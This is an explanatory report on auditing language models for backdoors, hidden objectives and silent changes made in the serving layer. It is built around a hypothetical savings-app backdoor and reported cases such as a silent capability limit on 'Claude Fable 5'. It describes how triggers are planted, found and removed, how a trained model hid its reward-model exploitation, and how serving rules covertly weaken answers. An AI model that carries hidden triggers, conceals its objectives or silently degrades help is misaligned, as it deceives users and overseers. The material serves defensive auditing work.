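Those experiments began with a known trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried the harder task of working backwards from the payload. The researchers searched for an artificial change to the activations that made the model perform the backdoored action, then looked for features that resembled that change. If the nearest feature concerned the year 2028, the trigger might be a statement that the year is 2028. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also assumes that the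 auditor already knows the payload, and it only covers triggers that have a meaning, so it would not apply to an arbitrary character.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested teams of auditors instead of a single tool. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models by exploiting those models' known flaws, and to hide that it was doing so. One flaw was that the reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the trained model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

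| Access | Teams | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Only prompts and answers | 1 | 0 |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. Their success is encouraging for audits that look inside the model, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. The training data contained a lot about the reward models' flaws, so a team might have succeeded without examining the activations. The model also pursued its objective in many kinds of conversation, whereas a backdoor with a rare marker would give auditors far fewer examples of odd behaviour to start from.

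### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article published on November 8, 2026, describes three ways to disable hidden backdoors. According to the article, two of them, meant for people who control more of the process, reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. One cleans adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. The other confines the backdoor to a separate block during training, so that developers can switch the block off before using the model.

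The third method comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026). It is for someone who doesn't know the trigger or the payload and has no clean copy of the model.

#### How the method works

Li and Kim first examined where fine-tuning had stored a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each block of the network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token's information separately. The backdoor still worked when the researchers undid the changes to all the attention parts, but disappeared when they undid the changes to all the MLP parts. They had to undo the changes to at least twelve consecutive MLP parts, because with fewer, the remaining ones could still activate the payload on their own.

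They then looked for changes that different backdoors have in common. They made six copies of the suspected model and trained a different backdoor into each, with its own trigger and payload. Each copy had a twin that received only the clean part of the same data. Subtracting the twins isolates the effect of the poisoned examples:

Δᵢ = weights of backdoored copy i − weights of its clean twin

Both twins begin with whatever backdoor the suspected model already has, so that largely cancels out. The researchers scored each channel, a small group of related weights:

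score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement between copies

Agreement is high when different backdoors push a channel in the same direction. The researchers reset the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the models on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

The table shows average attack success rates for five types of attack.

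| Model and payload | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, changed sentiment | 28% | 2% |
| 13 billion, changed sentiment | 52% | 3% |
| 7 billion, unjustified refusal | 82% | 7% |
| 13 billion, unjustified refusal | 88% | 26% |

The paper gives the starting average in the last row as 84.75%, but the five results in that row average 87.75%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same clean examples, without resetting any channels, barely changed the averages.

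The sentiment payload is fairly close to altered advice, since it changes an answer's tone without making the answer obviously broken. However, four of the ten sentiment backdoors worked on less than 7% of marked prompts to begin with, so there was little to remove. The refusal results are stronger evidence, and they also show that more than a quarter of attacks could survive in the larger model.

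#### How the researchers verified the removal

Li and Kim had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could send prompts with the real triggers before and after the procedure and compare the attack success rates. They also gave the models ten standard tests and a test of conversation quality. In the 7-billion-parameter model with one of the sentiment backdoors, the average on eight mostly multiple-choice tests fell from 66.3% to 62.8% after the attack and rose to 63.5% after the removal. The score for school mathematics fell from 23.0% to 13.6%, then rose to 17.6%. Conversation quality fell from 6.27 to 3.52, then recovered more fully, to 5.68.

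A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot repeat the main check and can only measure what happens to backdoors they have planted themselves. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a planted backdoor to try to remove an unknown one. The defender trains a known backdoor into the model and then trains it away, hoping to disrupt the unknown one as well. The method relies on the finding that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways. But removing the known backdoor would not prove that the unknown one had gone.

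Recovering part of the trigger makes the hidden behavior easier to suppress. Khilar used the recovered token to make a small edit to the weights, which cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 14% in 17 models. Further training on clean data left it at 99%. In another six models, deleting the token from every prompt resulted in an average rate of 5%, compared with 10% for editing the weights. The savings app's developer could similarly replace the look-alike apostrophe in every prompt. The rule would remain in the model, though, so anyone who used the model without this replacement step would still be exposed.

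### How test models differ from a real case

Nearly all these experiments use models with one deliberate backdoor and an easily recognised payload. The researchers know the backdoor exists and can check the answer at the end. The trading firm Jane Street has published models with hidden triggers as a public puzzle. Solvers have to find the triggers themselves, which is more realistic, but they still know there is something to find.

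An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know that. Such a model has also learned thousands of legitimate conditional rules, such as refusing certain requests or giving different savings advice to someone who mentions retirement. A tool that finds inputs with unusual effects will find many of these too, and someone has to decide which are suspicious. Tests on 13 clean models, or on the six that Khilar used to check for false alarms, give little indication of how long this sorting would take.

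The payload could also be much weaker than in the experiments above. Khilar's model went from giving the correct capital to agreeing with almost any wrong answer. A marker that raises recommendations of Fernhill Saver from 40% to 55% requires a smaller change to the model and might leave a fainter trace, but none of the experiments tested a payload like that.

Real backdoors could be easier to find in one respect, because many attackers would not bother to hide from a particular scanner. The available tools therefore seem most useful for checking a downloaded model for a crude backdoor. A clean result would be much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knew which tools the auditor would use.

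Anthropic has full access to Claude's weights and one of the largest teams working on these methods, but it is also cautious about them. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been hard to obtain, but that the team was having more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's customers cannot run them on Claude because the company does not release the model's weights.

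## What only the provider's records and disclosures can show

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the developer's prompt or the model's weights. Suppose the bank's provider wanted to favour Fernhill Saver whenever a request contained the look-alike apostrophe. Its serving layer could search each request for the character and run the model slightly differently when it found one. The developer's log would contain the usual prompt, and the weights would contain no rule about apostrophes for an auditor with a full copy to find.

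### Three ways to change an answer in the serving layer

Anthropic named three methods of this kind in the first version of its system card for Claude Fable 5: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Each needs a classifier or some other check to pick out which requests to alter.

The simplest method is to modify the prompt. The provider's software could add "Prefer accounts with guaranteed interest" to a flagged request before the model receives it. This might slightly raise the input token count on the developer's bill, but the provider calculates that count and can leave out the text it added.

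A steering vector changes the model's activations while it processes the prompt. At one or more layers, the software adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's own list, h:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often obtain v by subtracting one set of activations from another, as Anthropic did for its Sleeper Agents probe, but steering pushes the activations in that direction instead of just measuring them. The strength, α, can differ for every request. With invented lists of two numbers:

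```
h = (2.0, 1.0)     v = (-1.0, 0.5)

Ordinary request:  α = 0      h′ = (2.0, 1.0)
Flagged request:   α = 1.2    h′ = (0.8, 1.6)
```

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights alone. In a common version, the adapter consists of two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to a large matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The server can keep the adapter in a separate file and apply it only to flagged requests.

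The adapter would not have to recognise the apostrophe, because the classifier has already done that. It could recommend Fernhill Saver to everyone. An auditor who obtained the adapter and searched it for a trigger would then find none, and would also need the classifier to understand when customers got the altered advice.

| Method | What changes for a flagged request | Provider's record that would show it |
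|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The text the model receives | The final prompt |
| Steering vector | The activations | The vector, its strength and the layers it affects |
| Adapter | The weights in use for that request | The adapter file and the log of when the server loaded it |

A paired test would still detect all three but could not distinguish them from each other or from a rule trained into the weights.

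### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch post, it said an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to inform users each time this happened. It disclosed a fourth safeguard only in the system card, on page 13 of 319.

Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces it in full. The safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", for example work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of AI chips. Fable 5 itself would still answer, and Anthropic would not tell the user it had intervened. Anthropic introduced the three methods with "such as", so readers couldn't tell from the passage which of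 them it was using. In the current card, Anthropic describes the original safeguard only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That average conceals a large effect on a few customers. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent a typical number of requests each, the share of their requests affected would be:

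0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower the share. Still, a laboratory building its own model might have received weakened answers every day, even though an outsider sampling ordinary traffic would have seen almost none.

The company gave two reasons for the technical restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers whose safety measures might not match the power of what they built. The restriction would also work against people who ignored the company's terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

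The trigger was the subject of a request, not a secret marker, so anyone who had read the policy could guess roughly which requests the safeguard covered. The public also learned of the safeguard from Anthropic's document within hours of the release, before users had much chance to notice weaker answers. The case is therefore poor evidence of whether outsiders could have discovered the safeguard by testing.

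A cruder version might have been noticeable. According to the current card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model.

#### The objections

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Willison disliked the idea of a model corrupting its replies about chip design to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

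Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected more strongly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but asked why it had not used the same visible classifier for AI research. Because of this difference, the safeguard looked to him like a way to protect a commercial lead.

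Others made the commercial point too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

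These objections would also apply to a visible restriction. The best argument against secrecy in particular is that users can't report mistakes they can't see. Any classifier flags some innocent requests, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers by complaining when they misfired. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard later, and users would have noticed only a vague decline in quality. AI safety researchers were already unsure whether the safeguard covered their projects, since much of their work involves training and modifying language models.

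#### The arguments for silence

Secrecy does have a technical advantage. People trying to get around a classifier often send many versions of a prompt and keep whichever gets furthest. The UK's AI Security Institute has published an automated method that does this using only whether the classifier flags each attempt. A slightly worse answer is a much less useful signal than a notice that a safeguard was triggered.

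Anthropic later gave a related reason, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false alarms.

That seems to be a real trade-off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a visible downgrade from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the Wednesday after the release. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined its classifiers. But customers can respond to a visible false alarm by rephrasing the question or using another model, whereas they may build on an answer that was silently weakened.

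The technical argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to notify users in the case of cyberattacks and biological weapons. If silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic should have wanted it even more in those areas. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle but does not resolve it.

Commenters on that post disagreed about whether silence would have fooled a serious rival. One thought Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another asked how they could recognise a weakened answer if they had never seen the unweakened model. A rival could have compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 was much better at most programming but no better at building training pipelines, that would have been a strong clue. But it would not have shown whether a particular answer was affected,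 so the safeguard might still have wasted a lot of the rival's time.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls Anthropic's reasons for the restriction fully legitimate but its silence about the restriction a serious mistake.

#### The reversal

Late on June 10, about a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as in the other three categories, and users would see a notice each time. The company kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should have dropped. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

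One commenter soon encountered the new version when they asked Fable 5 to check and correct some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and the system passed the request to Opus 4.8. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card and listed the changes at the front. The list mentions an earlier version of the safeguard, but the current card no longer gives its wording, the three methods or the 0.03% estimate. An auditor who relies on a provider's disclosures should save a dated copy of each one.

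### Checking what Anthropic has disclosed since

According to the revised card, when a Fable 5 classifier flags a request, the programming interface blocks it by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can instead ask for automatic fallback to another model, and the response then records the switch. The savings app's developer can log this information. If recommendations of Fernhill Saver rose only in responses that recorded a switch, the change of model would be the obvious explanation.

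The card also shows how much the serving layer can affect results. Anthropic gave three models a test of programming tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Those switches probably account for most of the 3.7-point gap between two models with identical weights. An outside tester with access to both models could repeat the comparison on other subjects, but this would reveal a hidden rule only if the rule applied to just one of them.

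Anthropic wrote in its apology, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." That is a clear principle, but not a promise never to use an invisible safeguard again. The company said of Fable 5.2 that it had limited some AI development skills in training but did not alter them when serving the model. Users who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 had no direct way to confirm that the skills were not altered during serving.

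Outsiders can test both parts indirectly. Since Anthropic put Fable 5.2 at about the level of Opus 5.5 in the limited areas, a tester can give both models the same tasks, such as optimising code for AI chips. If Opus 5.5 solved 60% of them, detecting a true rate of 50% for Fable 5.2 would take about 380 tasks per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 384

A gap that large would suggest that Anthropic had understated the limits.

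To look for changes in the serving layer, the tester can vary things that should not affect a missing skill.

| What the tester changes | If the skill is simply missing | If the serving layer has a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The stated purpose of the code | About the same result | The result may change |
| The account that sends the request | About the same result | The result may change |
| The date, with the same model | About the same result | The result may change overnight |

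These tests can expose a false statement more easily than confirm a true one. A serving rule that recognises the code itself, whatever its stated purpose, would produce the results in the middle column. A difference between accounts would be harder to attribute to the model's weights, because they contain no information about who is paying. The tester would first have to check that the provider does not put account details into the prompt.

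Proving that the serving layer left a particular request alone requires the provider's own record of that request.

### Records for models that other people trained

A developer who downloads an open-weight model holds the weights and controls the serving layer, but it is the publisher who knows how the weights were produced. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can each lead coding agents to run an attacker's program.

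AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how little effort it can take to make a poisoned checkpoint. One person with a single graphics processor fine-tuned several models, each in 14 minutes to a few hours. Every time the models were asked to change the kernel of the Linux operating system, they added something potentially malicious. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. The trigger was the project itself, so there was no odd phrase to search for.

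The usual safety checks on downloaded models are meant to catch malicious code. Some older file formats can run a program as soon as someone opens the file, and attackers have exploited this. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent it, and scanners look for it in the older ones. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that none of these measures examines what the model does once it is running. It also argues that a conditional rule in the weights looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. That is a fair description of the scanners most developers use, but it is too pessimistic in general, because some weight-inspection methods have recovered triggers from small models.

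Banerjee notes that poisoned training examples can change a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished weights. Records from before and during training can help supply the missing evidence.

#### Where the data came from

A provenance record states where each training file came from, who handled it and which training runs used it. For the savings example, an invented record might look like this:

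```
File:       savings-dialogues-07
Supplier:   Contractor B, received 3 March
Contents:   1,000 customer questions with answers
Changes:    duplicates removed, 5 March
SHA-256:    9f2c...e41a
Used in:    fine-tuning runs 12 and 13
```

SHA-256 is a standard calculation that reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, known as its hash. Changing one apostrophe in the file produces a different hash. If the hash of the data now in storage does not match the one on record, somebody has altered the data or the record since March.

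An investigator could use the record to decide which files to read first and, if one of them turned out to be poisoned, whose other work to check. The record would not show that Contractor B's answers were honest.

#### Which checkpoint is running

A publisher can hash a finished checkpoint and sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against a tampered copy on a download site, but not against the publisher or against poison that entered before the signing, so a signed Fernhill backdoor would pass the check.

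The developer also has to connect each answer to a checkpoint. Vaughan (2026) found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, accepted whatever model the configured server offered. It could not compare the weights with a known hash or record which checkpoint had produced a session's output, so its own records would not link later complaints to a change of model. Vaughan recommends recording the hash and checking it at the start of each session.

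Customers of a commercial provider cannot hash the model file, since they never receive it. They could ask the provider to include a hash with each response, but they would have to trust that it belonged to the model that answered.

#### What changed during fine-tuning

Someone with the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can compare their weights and answers. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026) reports that, as of November 12, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

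An edit that small is a tiny part of a model. In a network built like the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each neuron in an MLP part has 12,288 weights, so even ten whole neurons would amount to:

10 × 12,288 / 6,700,000,000 ≈ 0.002%

If the developer has the original file and the new one is supposed to be an exact copy, the edit is easy to find. The hashes will differ, and subtracting one set of weights from the other will leave zeros everywhere except at the edited neurons. The edit is much harder to find if the publisher says it has also fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning can change nearly every weight a little. If the publisher saves a checkpoint after each stage, each change can be examined separately.

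As a supplement, the developer can run the same savings questions on both checkpoints, using prompts taken from the real app, and compare the answers. If recommendations of Fernhill Saver rise from 20% to 80% after fine-tuning on data meant to teach the model to write shorter answers, that data needs an explanation.

### Who can require an audit

Most of these records belong to companies that have little reason to show them to customers. As of early December 2026, outsiders have limited power to demand them.

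Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had reached a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The accord also calls for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could in principle inspect serving rules and training records, but the agreement to hire auditors does not guarantee that they will examine either. A customer such as the bank would also need the auditor to publish its findings in enough detail to be useful.

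The European Union's AI Act is more specific about poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

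The article would probably not help the savings app's customers. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but not general advice about where to keep savings. And the passage on third parties is about attackers, so it does not address a rule the provider adds deliberately.

A contract may be more useful to the bank than either of these. Before choosing a provider, the bank could require notice of any change to the model or the serving layer, a minimum period for keeping request records, and access for an independent auditor if a paired test shows an unexplained effect. A large bank could probably get some of these terms, but a two-person company that built the app on a standard account almost certainly could not.

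### An audit of the savings app, in order

Suppose the developer has customer complaints about Fernhill Saver and suspects the look-alike apostrophe. The developer should start with three steps that need only its own records, because they may make the rest unnecessary.

| Step | What to do | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserve the evidence | Exact requests and answers, with request numbers, model names and any fallback notices | The app's developer |
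| 2 | Run a paired test with a placebo | Captured prompts and the graded answers | The app's developer |
| 3 | Find out how the apostrophe got there and what else the app adds | Version history of the client and the prompt template | The app's maker |
| 4 | See what the provider did to the requests | Final prompts, classifier results, steering settings and adapters in use | The provider |
| 5 | Repeat the requests with those changes switched off | The same checkpoint and serving software | The provider |
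| 6 | Find when the rule entered the weights | Checkpoints saved during training | Whoever trained the model |
| 7 | Find the examples that taught it | Training data and provenance records | Whoever trained the model, and the data suppliers |
| 8 | Test the repair | Results for the same prompts before and after | The developer and the provider |

If the paired test shows no effect, the apostrophe is probably not the cause, and the developer should look for another difference between the customers who complained and the rest. If there is an effect and step 3 reveals a line of client code that adds a request to favour Fernhill Saver, the developer can delete the line and skip to step 8.

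Although the provider's logs are only step 4, the developer should ask for the relevant records as soon as the paired test shows an effect, because providers delete old ones.

#### Switching off one change at a time

In step 5, the auditor repeats the marked and clean requests under different conditions. These invented results come from a provider that uses both an added instruction and an adapter:

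| Condition | Fernhill Saver, clean | Fernhill Saver, marked |
|---|---|---|
| As customers received it | 20% | 80% |
| Without the added instruction | 20% | 78% |
| Without the adapter | 20% | 23% |
| Without either | 20% | 20% |

The adapter causes nearly all of the effect here, and the weights underneath it are clean. If the last row still showed 80% for marked requests, the rule would be in the weights and the auditor would go on to step 6.

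When a separate company hosts an open-weight model, the developer can get some of this information without the host's help by downloading the official checkpoint, confirming its hash and running the same requests locally. If the effect disappears, the cause is probably something the host added or changed. The developer should also check the chat template, since any rule in it would be downloaded with the model.

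#### Searching the training history

Suppose the trainer saved 64 checkpoints, and only the later ones respond to the apostrophe. The auditor can test one halfway through, then continue with whichever half contains the change. Finding the first affected checkpoint takes about six rounds:

log₂ 64 = 6

With an effect of 60 percentage points, about 30 answers to each version of the prompt would be enough in each round. The auditor should also test the checkpoints on either side of the result, because backdoors sometimes fade and return during training.

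Step 7 then covers only the data the model trained on between two checkpoints. The auditor can search it for the bytes CA BC and compare the answers in examples with and without them. If all 50 examples containing the look-alike recommend Fernhill Saver, against 20% of the other 950, the auditor has found a likely source. The provenance record shows who supplied those 50. A contractor may have planted them, or they may have come from a branch whose staff earned a commission. Emails, contracts and interviews would be better evidence of intent than anything in the model.

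#### Checking the provider's records

From step 4 onwards, the auditor depends on a company that may be the one under suspicion. The developer's saved requests provide some protection. The developer, not the provider, should choose which request numbers to examine, and should choose them at random from the marked ones. If the provider had falsified its records for 10% of those requests, a random sample of 30 would include at least one false record about 96% of the time:

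1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

To check for a false record, the auditor can also rebuild the conditions it describes on a machine they control and send the saved requests again. If the provider has left the adapter out of its records, the model will recommend Fernhill Saver in response to about 20% of the marked requests in the reconstruction, while the developer's log shows that customers got that advice 80% of the time.
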